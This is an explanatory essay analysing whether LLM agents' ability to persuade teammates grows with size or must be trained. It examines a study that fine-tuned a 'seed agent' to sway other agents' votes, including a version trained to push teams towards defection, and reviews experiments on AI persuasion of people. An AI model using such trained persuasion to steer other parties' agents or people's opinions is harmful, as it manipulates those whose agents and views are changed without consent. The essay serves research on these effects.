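# Does persuading teammates improve with model size, or must it be trained?

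## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It becomes an agent when developers give it a task and let it act or exchange messages. Companies increasingly put agents to work alongside other agents, and one agent can change what the others do by arguing with them. It is an open question whether this ability grows as models get larger or whether developers have to train it deliberately.

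In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), to imitate cooperative arguments written by Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. They then put this "seed agent" on a team with four unmodified copies of Qwen3-14B, in a game where the team repeatedly decides whether to cooperate with a rival. The team cooperated in 62.2% of rounds, up from 24.8% without the seed agent. When Kimi K2 took the seed agent's place with a cooperative prompt (an instruction to maximise everyone's welfare), it raised the team's cooperation less than the smaller seed agent had.

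The experiment alone cannot establish that size matters little for persuasion, although the results seem to suggest this and it may be right. The two models differ in many ways besides size, and a team's rate of cooperation depends on more than how well one member argues.

### The game

The teams played the Red-Black Game, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two parties each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Any situation with this tension between private and common gain is called a social dilemma.

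The Red-Black Game is played between two teams of five. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points; if both defect, each loses 3; if only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. A team therefore scores better by defecting, whatever its rival does, but when both defect, each loses 3 points when it could have gained 3.

A game has ten rounds. Rounds five, eight and ten count three, five and ten times as much as the others, so a game is worth 25 ordinary rounds, and two teams that cooperate throughout collect 150 points between them. Before each vote, the agents post their recommendations and reasons one after another, so later speakers can answer earlier ones. Then all five vote and the majority decides. The cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which the team's majority votes to cooperate.

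Hsing and colleagues report that the rival in their main experiments defected in every round. Against such a rival, a team that always cooperates loses 150 points over the game, while a team that always defects loses only 75. Cooperating does, however, raise the two teams' combined score from −150 to zero. The seed agent was therefore arguing for a sacrifice, and its teammates had a good selfish reason to refuse.

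### Size, capability and post-training

Model size is the number of parameters, which can mean either all the parameters a model has or only those it uses for each token (a word or fragment of a word). The two counts differ for Kimi K2 because it is a "mixture-of-experts" model: many of its parameters sit in separate blocks, and it uses only a few of the blocks for each token. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), its developers' technical report, the model has 1.04 trillion parameters in total and about 32 billion active at a time. Qwen3-14B is "dense", which means that it uses all its parameters for every token. The teacher, Kimi K2, is therefore about seventy times the size of its student, Qwen3-14B, by total parameters and a little over twice its size by active parameters.

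The inactive parameters seem to contribute something. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a different family of models despite its name, compares a model with 36 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active, to a dense 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. The sparser model matches the dense one or comes within a few points of it on every benchmark. The Kimi developers found that adding blocks while holding the active number fixed modestly improved a model's predictions. The design they chose uses one block in 48. To predict text equally well, a design that uses one in eight needed about 1.7 times as much training computation, and a design that uses one in 32 needed 1.15 times as much. So "much larger" is a fair description of Kimi K2, but a factor of seventy probably overstates the gap.

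Some researchers instead measure scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in a model's initial training. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) does this, and its figures for open models work out at six operations per parameter per token of training text. On this measure, a model trained on a lot of text can rank above one with more parameters. Training Llama3-8B on 15 trillion tokens took about twice as much compute as training Qwen1.5-14B on 4 trillion.

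Capability is general performance on tasks such as reasoning, mathematics and coding. Model size, data and training methods all contribute to it. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) claims that Qwen3's 14-billion-parameter base model performs about as well as the previous generation's 32-billion-parameter model. Training aimed at one kind of work can have an even larger effect. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) claims that a 250-billion-parameter model trained for Korean office work roughly matches a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on a test of that work. The developers' earlier model scored 3.4 on the same test, and the new one scored 86.8. This is the developers' own claim about one test, but it is a reason not to infer a particular skill from a parameter count.

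Post-training is all the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. Several methods matter here.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust a model's parameters to make it more likely to produce a set of example responses. The penalty for each token in an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so less probable tokens lead to larger corrections. Hsing and colleagues trained their seed agent this way.

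Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may copy the teacher's text, as the seed agent did, or learn to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. A larger teacher does not necessarily make a better student. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), which reports experiments on distillation during pre-training, weaker teachers could improve stronger students, and in one setting a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters did better than one with 8 billion. Those experiments did not involve arguing, but they make the seed agent's result somewhat less surprising. The way Hsing and colleagues chose their training examples also helps explain it. They prompted Kimi K2 to answer earlier speakers and appeal to collective welfare, then kept only responses that voted for cooperation on principle, so the student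 learned from a selection that did not represent how Kimi K2 ordinarily behaves.

A reward model is a model trained to score responses. Developers often use one in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. Hackenburg and colleagues instead used theirs to select replies. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies, and the reward model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. They count this as post-training, although it doesn't change the persuading model's parameters.

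Comparing released models reveals little about the effect of size. Kimi K2 and Qwen3-14B, for example, also differ in training data and post-training, so comparing them cannot show which difference is responsible for a gap in persuasion. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens and Qwen3-14B on about 36 trillion, so the smaller model had more than twice as much text. Kimi K2 then went through several stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a four-stage process for that family's flagship models, while the smaller ones, including Qwen3-14B, were distilled from larger Qwen3 models, which needs less compute. Qwen3-14B, the seed agent, had therefore already learned from other models before Kimi K2 became its teacher.

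A cleaner design holds either training or size fixed and varies the other. For part of their study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of many sizes the same post-training, 100,000 general conversations, so that differences in post-training could not explain differences in persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently equal in scale but post-trained differently by OpenAI, differed by 3.5 percentage points in how far they moved people's opinions. The seed agent and the original Qwen3-14B also share a size but differ in training. Their scores differ by one question in 1,319 on a standard test of school mathematics, and both solve 83 of 164 problems on a coding test. Any effect of the fine-tuning on the team's votes therefore came without a measurable change in capability on those two tests.

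### Disposition and skill

Suppose an agent with a cooperative disposition but little persuasive skill tells its team every round that cooperating is right, and never answers the teammate who keeps pointing out that they lost six points last time. An agent on another team has plenty of persuasive skill but a disposition to defect. It grants that mutual cooperation would be best for everyone, lists the rounds in which the rival has taken advantage, and reminds the team that the next round counts tenfold.

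An agent's disposition is what it tends to choose or argue for. Its persuasive skill is how far its arguments move listeners towards the position it argues for. If we confuse the two, a highly cooperative agent can look persuasive merely because it votes the right way, and a skilled persuader can look like a failure because it argues for a different outcome.

Disposition also does not follow size or capability in any simple way. When Hsing and colleagues compared seven models to choose a teacher, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, averaged a combined score of 99.6 out of 150, while OpenAI's far more capable GPT-5.2-Thinking averaged 78. Kimi K2 scored highest, at 127, and Qwen3-14B lowest, at 25. Teams of only unmodified Llama-3.1-8B agents cooperated in 62% to 70% of rounds, far more often than teams of the larger Qwen3-14B. Hsing and colleagues attributed Llama's cooperation to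 its post-training, which they could not inspect.

Persuasive skill matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, because many groups of agents have no single designer. A company can retrain its own agent but not those of its suppliers or competitors. If its agent argues well, it may persuade the others to behave as the company wants without anyone changing their parameters. That behaviour need not benefit anyone else. When Hsing and colleagues used the same method to train a seed agent to argue for defection, cooperation in a team of Llama agents fell from 62% to 13%.

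### Two ways to measure persuasion

With human listeners, researchers usually measure persuasion by how much opinions change. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, to account for changes in people's answers that the model didn't cause. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points. If the group that talked with the model averages 59 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 9 points.

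In the same experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points, or 41%, more than a 200-word message by the same model. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested only written messages, 720 in total from 24 models, so its estimates do not carry over directly to conversation.

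When the listeners are models, researchers can count changed votes or ask a model how strongly it holds a belief before and after it reads an argument. Hsing and colleagues record how many unmodified teammates switch their intended vote to match the seed agent's recommendation. The cooperation rate is a less precise measure of persuasion because the seed agent votes too. Once it has voted to cooperate, only two of its four teammates need to do the same for a majority, so some rounds will reach one without anyone having changed their mind. To separate the effect of the seed agent's arguments from the effect of its vote, Hsing and colleagues ran a "mute test" in which it could still vote and announce its vote but could give no reasons. If cooperation falls when the reasons are removed, the arguments were responsible for some of it.

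These measures can't be converted into one another. A person can move 3 points on a scale and still vote the same way, while a model that is nearly undecided may change its vote after slight persuasion. Models and people may also be persuaded by different things. Evidence that a larger model persuades more voters is some reason to expect it to persuade more agents, but not proof.

The evidence is divided among three positions. Hsing and colleagues argue that models must be trained to persuade teammates because general capability alone does not produce this skill. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support a second position, that larger models are more persuasive among models with the same post-training. A third position, opposed to both, is that more capable models can be worse teammates because stronger reasoning may lead an agent to free-ride, benefiting from others' cooperation without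 contributing.

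## The case that the skill must be trained

According to Hsing and colleagues, fine-tuning gave their seed agent the habits of engaging with teammates, reframing their objections and building on what earlier speakers have said. They say a prompt can specify what a model should aim for but doesn't teach it how to deliberate.

The claim that persuasion must be trained, because neither size nor instructions would be enough, depends mostly on how well larger models persuade their teammates. The seed agent's own results support a more modest claim, that developers can train a 14-billion-parameter model to win over its teammates, but less firmly than the jump from 24.8% to 62.2% suggests.

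In *Alignment Propagation*, an earlier version of the work, Zheng, Hsing and colleagues reported almost the same figures: 26% without a seed agent, 62% with one and 96% with five. This is not an independent replication, because the same people ran what looks like the same experiment.

### The teammates' instructions

Hsing and colleagues wrote eight scenarios for the Red-Black Game, all with the same underlying structure. They used five for training: climate adaptation, vaccine sharing, AI safety research, economic relief in an election year, and a software patch. They held back the other three for testing: a bare version with only colours and points, a trade war, and a dispute over graphics processors on a shared cluster. The headline cooperation rates come from these three scenarios, which were new to the seed agent, although it had already trained on the same underlying game.

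In each round, the agents rate from 0 to 3 how much they want to speak, and the ratings set the speaking order. After the vote, the simulation deletes the discussion and keeps only the result, so a seed agent has to make its case from scratch ten times, even to teammates who agreed with it before.

The seed agent's proposal loses points for its own team if the rival defects. But the primary objective in the agents' instructions is the total economic welfare of both nations in the trade scenario, and the combined output of both teams in the graphics-processor scenario. In the bare version, the objective is "MAXIMUM TOTAL POINTS", which could mean the team's total or everyone's.

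If the aim is a combined total, cooperating is always the better vote. Write x = 1 if the team cooperates and x = 0 if it defects, and define y in the same way for the rival. The two teams' combined score in an ordinary round is then

6 × (x + y − 1),

which comes to 6 if both cooperate, 0 if only one does and −6 if neither does. Switching from defection to cooperation adds 6 points whatever the rival chooses. The figures in the stories work the same way. In the trade scenario, open trade on both sides is worth 250,000 jobs in total, one-sided tariffs are worth 150,000 (a gain of 300,000 for one nation and a loss of 150,000 for the other), and mutual tariffs cost 200,000. Keeping trade open improves the combined total by 350,000 jobs if the rival imposes tariffs and by 100,000 if it doesn't.

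So in two of the three test scenarios, a teammate that votes to defect is voting against its own primary objective. It may be giving in to pressure from the rest of the briefing, which in the trade scenario includes furious unions, hostile advertisements and a warning not to be "the sucker at this table". A seed agent can succeed in these scenarios by pointing out what the instructions already require. That is still persuasion, and probably a useful kind, but it's easier than talking a selfish agent into a sacrifice.

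### Training the seed agent

Hsing and colleagues chose Kimi K2 as the teacher for how cooperatively it played, a matter of disposition, and not for any success in changing minds. GLM-4.6V, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came within three points of it in the comparison they used to choose. The researchers chose Qwen3-14B as the student because it did worst, scoring −120 on the climate scenario and −42 on AI safety research, and they reasoned that a method able to repair the worst model must be robust. Choosing the worst model also left the most room for improvement.

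The training data came from 10,000 games against nine scripted rivals. One script always defects and another always cooperates. A third plays "tit for tat", cooperating first and then copying the team's previous move. A fourth cooperates at random about 80% of the time, and the others follow fixed patterns, such as defecting only in the rounds that count for more.

At each turn, Kimi K2 received the state of the game, its teammates' messages and a "meta-prompt", an instruction that described the ideal reply. The reply had to analyse the situation, respond to earlier speakers, reason about collective welfare, stay cooperative even after the rival had exploited the team, and use persuasion rather than threats of retaliation. It had to end with a vote to cooperate. In one sample reply, the speaker agrees with a teammate about long-term benefits, grants that another teammate's worry about exploitation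 is valid, and answers that steady cooperation makes it easier for the rival to return to the deal. The dataset contains 300,000 replies, averaging about 300 tokens each.

The quality check that followed discarded replies that reasoned from retaliation or purely from results. It included a numerical score:

quality = 0.3 × adherence + 0.3 × welfare + 0.2 × influence + 0.2 × robustness.

Adherence is the share of rounds in which the team cooperated. Welfare is the final combined score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Robustness is how often the team cooperated in the round after the rival had defected. Influence is how often the *rival* cooperated in the round after the team did, with a bonus when the rival had switched from defection. Despite its name, it doesn't measure persuasion. Nearly all the scripted rivals ignore what the team does, so for most of the data influence depends on which script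 the rival was running.

None of the four components records whether a teammate changed its mind. If the training taught persuasion, it did so by having the student imitate replies that looked like good persuasion, without checking whether they persuaded anyone. Optimising directly for changed votes might produce a better persuader, and Hsing and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning would produce stronger seed agents.

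The training method was Low-Rank Adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. Where the model has a large table of numbers W, LoRA substitutes

W + (α/r) × B × A,

where B and A are two much thinner tables, r is their shared narrow dimension and α sets how strongly the correction counts. Hsing and colleagues used r = 128 and α = 256, which doubles the correction, and went through the data three times. Since every reply contained both an argument and a cooperative vote, the student learned to argue for cooperation and to choose it at the same time. That makes it hard to tell afterwards which of the two moved the team.

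### How much the seed agent's vote explains

When all five agents on a team were trained seeds, teams cooperated in 95.6% of rounds in the test scenarios. Cooperation rates were similar in the training and test scenarios for every number of seeds. Agents that were only prompted to cooperate did worse than trained seeds in every setting.

When a team has a single seed agent, some of the rise in cooperation must come from that agent's vote. A simple calculation, which is not one that Hsing and colleagues make, gives an idea of how much. Suppose that each of five unmodified agents votes to cooperate with the same probability p, independently of the others. The team cooperates when at least three of them do, which has probability

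10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

Setting this equal to 24.8%, the rate without a seed agent, gives p of about 36%. Now replace one agent with a silent one that always votes to cooperate. The team needs only two of the remaining four votes, and the probability of getting them is

1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³,

or about 45%. So a seed agent that never opened its mouth could account for 20 of the 37 points. To reach 62%, each teammate's probability of voting to cooperate has to rise from 36% to about 46%. A ten-point shift per listener is still a real effect. It is a good deal smaller than the impression one gets from a cooperation rate that more than doubles.

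The same calculation works for larger numbers of seeds, and the table below lists its values beside the results. The last column comes from the mute test, in which seeds gave no reasons.

| Seed agents on a team of five | Cooperation measured | Expected from silent agents that always vote to cooperate | Cooperation with seeds muted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 45% | 38% |
| 2 | 82% | 74% | 44% |
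| 3 | 89% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 100% | 50% |

With two seeds, their votes alone could explain most of the result. With three or more, the seeds have a majority, so the cooperation rate can't show whether they persuaded anyone. The single-seed teams therefore provide the best evidence about persuasion.

The independence assumption is certainly false, because the agents read one another's recommendations before they vote. If teammates tend to vote as a block, one extra vote rarely changes the outcome, so more of the rise must come from persuasion. But if the unmodified teams often fell one vote short, the extra vote explains more of it. The seed agent also doesn't always vote to cooperate. Teams made up only of seeds failed to cooperate in 4.4% of rounds, which under the same assumptions means that each seed votes to cooperate about 82% of the time. A silent agent that voted to cooperate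 that often would raise the team's cooperation rate only to 39%, so persuasion would have to explain more of the rise.

The count of teammates who changed their intended vote is more direct evidence. In teams with one seed, 61 changes went towards cooperation and 28 went away from it. With four seeds, 37 went towards it and none went away. But nearly a third of the changes in single-seed teams went against the seed agent's aim, so some of the changes towards cooperation might also have happened without the seed. The counts cover teams with one to four seeds. A count for teams with no seeds would show how often Qwen3-14B agents persuade each other without one.

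### The mute test

In the mute test, Hsing and colleagues restricted seeds to bare recommendations, such as "I vote BLACK" (black is the colour for cooperation). Cooperation in single-seed teams fell from 62% to 38%. Because the muted seeds still vote, the researchers conclude that the content of the arguments drives the effect.

The results for larger numbers of seeds make this hard to accept as it stands. Four muted seeds hold four of the team's five votes, so if they had all voted to cooperate, the team would have cooperated every time. It cooperated in only 50% of rounds. The team defects only if at least two of the four seeds vote to defect, so this must have happened in half of all rounds. Muting the seeds removed their arguments from the discussion and also changed their votes.

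It isn't obvious why. One possibility is that every reply in the training data gave its reasons first and its vote last. A language model's next words depend on the words it has already written, so a seed agent that cannot write out the case for cooperation may be much less inclined to choose it. Another possibility is that unmodified teammates persuaded the muted seeds. In a team with four muted seeds, the only member still giving reasons is the unmodified one, which often favours defection.

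Either way, the fall from 62% to 38% combines two effects. The teammates no longer hear the seed agent's arguments, and the seed agent votes less reliably. Under the voting model, a 50% cooperation rate with four muted seeds means that each votes to cooperate about 54% of the time. If a lone muted seed were equally unreliable, the team's rate would drop from 62% to about 45%, or 17 of the 24 points, even if its teammates stayed as persuaded as before. A lone muted seed may well have been more reliable than this, so the 17 points only illustrate how large the second effect could be.

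Removing the reasons lowered cooperation in every case, so they matter to these teams, but the test doesn't show that they worked mainly on the unmodified teammates. A cleaner test would let the seed agent write its full argument and then hide the text from its teammates. The seed agent's own vote should then stay roughly the same, and any fall in cooperation would come from the teammates. Researchers could also do the reverse by showing the team a seed agent's argument but having an unmodified agent cast its vote.

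### The rival's behaviour

How hard the seed agent's task was also depends on what the other team was doing. Hsing and colleagues mention the rival that always defects only in an appendix, and the welfare figures they report for the mute test could not have occurred against that rival.

Adding up the earlier formula over a whole game, in which the ten rounds count as 25 ordinary ones, gives a combined score of

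150 × (c + d − 1),

where c is the share of the game in which the team cooperates and d is the rival's share, with both shares counting the heavier rounds more. If the rival always defects, d is zero, and the score can reach zero only if the team cooperates in every round. A team that cooperates half the time would typically score about −75. Even if it always defected in the lightest rounds it could do no better than −30. Yet for teams that cooperated in 50% of rounds, Hsing and colleagues report a combined score of 0.

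The scores imply that the rival cooperated about as often as the team did in every case, as one would expect if the rival played tit for tat or was a second team with the same make-up. A team that cooperated in 50% of rounds and scored 0 must have faced a rival that also cooperated half the time. Teams with two muted seeds cooperated in 44% of rounds and scored −13, which implies that the rival cooperated in about 47%. Teams with one muted seed cooperated in 38% of rounds and scored −31, which implies about 41% for the rival.

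The appendix may be wrong about the main experiments, or the mute test may have used a different rival from the runs that Hsing and colleagues compare it with. If the rivals were different, that would further weaken the mute test, because the two columns would differ in more than the muting.

If the rival played tit for tat, the seed agent would have been correcting a mistake, because a team that cooperates now meets a cooperative rival in the next round. Working backwards from round ten, a team that cares only about its own points does best by defecting in rounds eight and ten, where the multipliers make defection worthwhile, and cooperating in the rest, except round five, where both choices come out equal. It would therefore cooperate in seven or eight of the ten rounds. Unmodified teams cooperated only 24.8% of the time and a team with one seed 62.2%, both less than self-interest would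 recommend against such a rival. One successful argument early in the game could also have kept the team cooperating for several rounds, because the rival's cooperation in return would seem to confirm it.

### After the seed agents leave

Once some teams had settled into steady cooperation, Hsing and colleagues replaced every seed agent with an unmodified one. In one condition, cooperation was 82.5% afterwards. They call this partial internalisation of a norm, meaning the teammates had to some extent adopted cooperation as their own rule.

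The teammates seem to have had nowhere to keep such a rule, since their parameters never change and the simulation deletes each discussion when the round ends. Only the result of the previous round remains. An unmodified agent that reads that both teams cooperated and gained 3 points each has a reason to keep cooperating, even if nobody ever argued for it. This form of persistence is useful because a seed agent might be needed only to start cooperation. But it would depend on a rival that reciprocates. If the rival always defected, the previous result would show a loss of 6 points, and continued cooperation would be much more surprising.

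Persistence also varied by scenario. It was nearly perfect for vaccine sharing and AI safety research, and much weaker for the bare version and the election-year scenario. The vaccine-sharing result may have little to do with the seeds. When Hsing and colleagues compared candidate models, Qwen3-14B scored 138 out of 150 on that scenario before any fine-tuning, although it apparently had the cooperative prompt at the time. It scored −42 on AI safety research in the same comparison, so the persistence in that scenario does need an explanation.

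### Larger teams

A single vote counts for much less in a team of ten or fifteen, so larger teams are a better place to look for persuasion. Hsing and colleagues ran five games for each team size on the trade and graphics-processor scenarios. In teams of ten, cooperation was 40% for trade and 42% for graphics processors without seeds, and 98% and 100% with the fewest seeds they tried. In teams of fifteen, cooperation went from 52% to 100% for trade and from 60% to 98% for graphics processors.

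The table of results lists that lowest number as one seed, while the text gives it as 20% of the team, which would be two seeds in ten. The seeds' own votes cannot explain the jump in either case. Under the same independence assumption as before, and taking six votes as a majority of ten, one guaranteed cooperative vote would raise the trade figure from 40% to about 52%, and two would raise it to about 66%. The measured figure was 98%, which is the strongest evidence in the study that the seed agents influenced their teammates.

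Hsing and colleagues suggest that each argument reaches more listeners in a larger team, and that teammates who are persuaded then repeat it to others, which could produce a cascade. But a larger team also has more unmodified members who may argue for defection, and they don't explain why the cooperative arguments would spread and those wouldn't. The seed's argument may win because the instructions support it.

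The same set of games includes teams of five, whose results differ greatly from the headline result. Adding one seed raised cooperation from 32% to 36% in the trade scenario and from 78% to 80% in the graphics-processor scenario, both well within the variation between games. Cooperation in the trade scenario rose substantially only with two seeds, reaching 72%. Hsing and colleagues therefore place the tipping point for five-member teams at about 40% seeds, although elsewhere they treat one seed in five as enough.

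The baselines also disagree. If unmodified teams cooperate 32% of the time on trade and 78% on graphics processors, their average over all three test scenarios must be at least 37%, even if the bare version had no cooperative rounds. The headline baseline is 24.8%. Some difference between the two sets of games, whether the rival, the settings or just chance, must explain the gap. Cooperation also varied without any seed agent. In the graphics-processor scenario, unmodified teams cooperated 78% of the time with five members, 42% with ten and 60% with fifteen.

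One seed in a team of five may therefore have a large effect or hardly any. The result for larger teams is clearer, but it is based on five games per cell in two scenarios, and the agents in both are instructed to maximise the combined total.

### Transfer to Sugarscape

All of these games share one set of payoffs. To test whether the training carries over to a different setting, Hsing and colleagues put their agents into a version of Sugarscape, a model from 1996. In the original, according to American University's lecture notes *Sugarscape*, mobile agents compete for a renewable resource spread across a landscape, and an agent that cannot meet its needs drops out.

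In the new version, 100 language-model agents live on a 20-by-20 grid for 100 time steps. They need both sugar and spice to survive. Half use up sugar quickly and the other half use up spice quickly, so most need to trade. When two agents meet, they chat, negotiate an exchange and then decide separately whether to hand over what they promised. That last step is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since an agent can take the other's goods and keep its own. Afterwards the agents update their beliefs about trust, fairness and cooperation.

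One experiment in Sugarscape compared a population of seed agents with a population of unmodified Qwen3-14B agents. Every agent was prompted to accumulate as much as possible and to treat trust as a liability. The seeds completed 91.5% of their trades, while the unmodified agents completed 21.6%. Of the seeds, 85% died of old age, compared with 13% of the unmodified agents. The seeds also held about three times as much wealth when they died. They had not been trained in Sugarscape, so their training transferred to a different task.

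The transfer, though, was in the seeds' own behaviour, and the seed population had no unmodified agents for them to persuade. The experiment shows that a trained disposition to cooperate survives a change of environment and a selfish prompt, but it does not test persuasive skill. Hsing and colleagues add that the seeds' self-rated moral leaning moved towards cooperation, while that of the unmodified agents hardly changed, moving by 0.046 on a scale from −1 to 1.

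A further experiment did test influence on others. It mixed seeds, this time with altruistic prompts, into a population of unmodified agents that began with neutral beliefs. A useful measure of influence is how often the neutral agents traded successfully with one another, because a seed's own good conduct cannot raise that figure directly.

| Seeds in the population | Seed with neutral agent | Neutral agents with each other, whole run | Neutral agents with each other, steps 61–80 |
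|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 82.9% | 34.5% | 9.7% |
| 40% | 78.4% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 76.1% | 38.2% | 55.3% |

Neutral agents traded well with seeds but kept trading badly with each other. Even when seeds made up half the population, trades between neutral agents improved by only 3.4 points over the whole run. The late figures look better, but three-quarters of the neutral agents starved when there were no seeds, so the trades by step 61 may come from a small and unrepresentative group of survivors.

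Hsing and colleagues attribute the weaker spread to how agents meet. In the Red-Black Game one argument reaches everyone, whereas in Sugarscape a seed reaches one partner at a time, and neutral agents may turn pessimistic before they have met enough seeds. On a five-point scale of how much they valued cooperation, agents that completed five or fewer trades lost one point, while those that completed more than twenty gained 0.75. This fits the explanation, but agents already turning against cooperation would also have completed fewer trades.

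They also write that trained agents succeed in pairwise trading by behaving reliably enough to keep an exchange going, not by persuading their partners. The evidence that the seed agent can change another agent's mind comes instead from the Red-Black Game, especially from the teams of ten and fifteen.

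## The case that larger models persuade better

The best evidence that larger models persuade better comes from experiments on people. Researchers have tested single written messages and conversations, and have compared AI with expert human persuaders. Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), was lead or joint lead author of all these studies, so their results are not independent, although the participants, models and formats differ.

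### Written messages

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked 25,982 US adults how much they agreed with one of ten policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college. Beforehand, about three-quarters read a message of around 200 words from one of 24 language models, 5% read one written by a human, and the rest read nothing.

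Twenty-two of the models were open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned all of these on the same 10,000 examples of following general instructions. The other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were leading commercial models when the survey ran in spring 2024. Their sizes are not public, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each, and found much the same results when they assumed a trillion.

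A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.77 points on a 100-point scale. Larger models did better, by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count. The expected gap between a model with N₁ parameters and a larger one with N₂ is therefore

1.26 × ln(N₂ / N₁).

Doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points. A tenfold increase adds 2.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.3. Going from 7 billion parameters to 300 billion, a factor of 43, adds 4.7, which is large compared with the less than six points by which an average message moves people.

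The returns diminish quickly, though. Each extra point requires a model with about 2.2 times as many parameters. That means adding 8 or 9 billion parameters to a model with 7 billion, and about 360 billion to one with 300 billion.

These figures are based on active parameters, for which the formula gives Kimi K2 an advantage of about one point over Qwen3-14B. Counting all of Kimi K2's parameters would raise that to 5.4 points. Neither number is a real prediction, because the two models had different post-training, but the expected advantage of a mixture-of-experts model depends heavily on which parameters are counted.

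The trend across all 24 models is better evidence about the effect of size than a comparison of any two. Hackenburg and colleagues found that Qwen1.5-7B was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4-Turbo, despite an expected gap of 4.7 points. This is partly because models of the same size differ, so a good small model can be more persuasive than its size predicts. The comparison is also imprecise. The way the researchers assigned participants implies that only about 350 people read messages from each of the smallest models, compared with roughly 2,400 for each commercial model. With so few readers, a real gap of a few points could easily fail to reach significance.

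It is less clear how far the trend continues. The researchers had planned to fit the logarithmic relation, which never levels off. They later tried other curves, and the one that fitted best does level off. If that curve is right, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than a model with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive. Under the logarithmic relation, those gains would be 2.9 and 5.8 points. The two curves fit the existing data almost equally well. When predicting a model left out of the calculation, their average errors were 1.40 and 1.47 points. The choice between them therefore matters much more for future models than for the ones in the experiment.

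The benefit of size also varied by issue. In the 2024 version of the work, Hackenburg and colleagues found that messages about affirmative action persuaded people little, and that larger models added little to the effect. On veterans' healthcare, both the average effect and the benefit of size were larger. Size may increase the effect by a similar proportion on every issue, which would mean a gain of fewer points on issues where people are hard to persuade.

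The effects of individual messages varied even more, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points after allowing for the issue, the model and its size. That is more than the expected gain from a tenfold increase in size. If a developer could predict which of a model's drafts would work best, choosing that draft might increase persuasion more than using a much larger model.

### Completing the task

To find out what the larger models were doing better, Hackenburg and colleagues measured each message's length, readability, variety of vocabulary, share of moral and emotional words, and "task completion". Only task completion significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. A message scored one point each for being legible, staying on the assigned topic, and arguing for the assigned side.

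Models with an average score of 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect, while the effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and the two commercial models received the maximum score.

Suppose, for example, that every on-topic message moves readers by 8 points and every off-topic message moves them by none. A small model that stays on topic half the time will average 4 points, and a large one that always stays on topic will average 8, even though the small model's on-topic messages are just as persuasive. The larger model will appear to argue better if we compare the two by size alone, but the advantage disappears when we compare only models that stay on topic equally often.

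The researchers made the second comparison by adding the task completion score to the statistical calculation that relates persuasion to size. The effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant, while task completion still predicted persuasion.

Size still matters if larger models are more persuasive because they complete the task more reliably. In that case, the adjustment only shows how size has its effect. But once a model always writes coherent messages on the right topic and for the right side, it cannot complete the task any more reliably, and larger models would need some other advantage to keep becoming more persuasive.

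The researchers are right to be cautious about this explanation, because they did not plan the analysis in advance and could not assign task completion scores at random. The score may partly be a proxy for some other, unmeasured quality that improves with model size.

But if the explanation is correct, there is less reason to expect Kimi K2 to be more persuasive than a 14-billion-parameter model from 2025, which can presumably also stay on topic for 200 words. One of the three criteria, arguing for the assigned side, also has little to do with arguing well, since a model that argues for the wrong side may still argue well. Some of the apparent growth in persuasive skill could therefore be better instruction-following.

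### Conversations

A 200-word message may be too short to show how well a larger model can persuade. In a conversation, the model can find out why someone disagrees and respond, which is closer to what an agent does when it argues with its teammates.

The conversation experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025, were much larger than the message experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, covering 707 political positions. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The researchers measured scale by training compute and found that persuasion rose by 1.59 points with each tenfold increase in compute (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

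That figure combines open models with commercial ones that had very different post-training. Among the open models that received identical post-training, the gain was 1.83 points per tenfold increase in training compute (1.42 to 2.25). The largest of these had 405 billion parameters and took about 5,000 times as much compute to train as the smallest, which had half a billion. At that rate, the gap between them comes to nearly 7 points.

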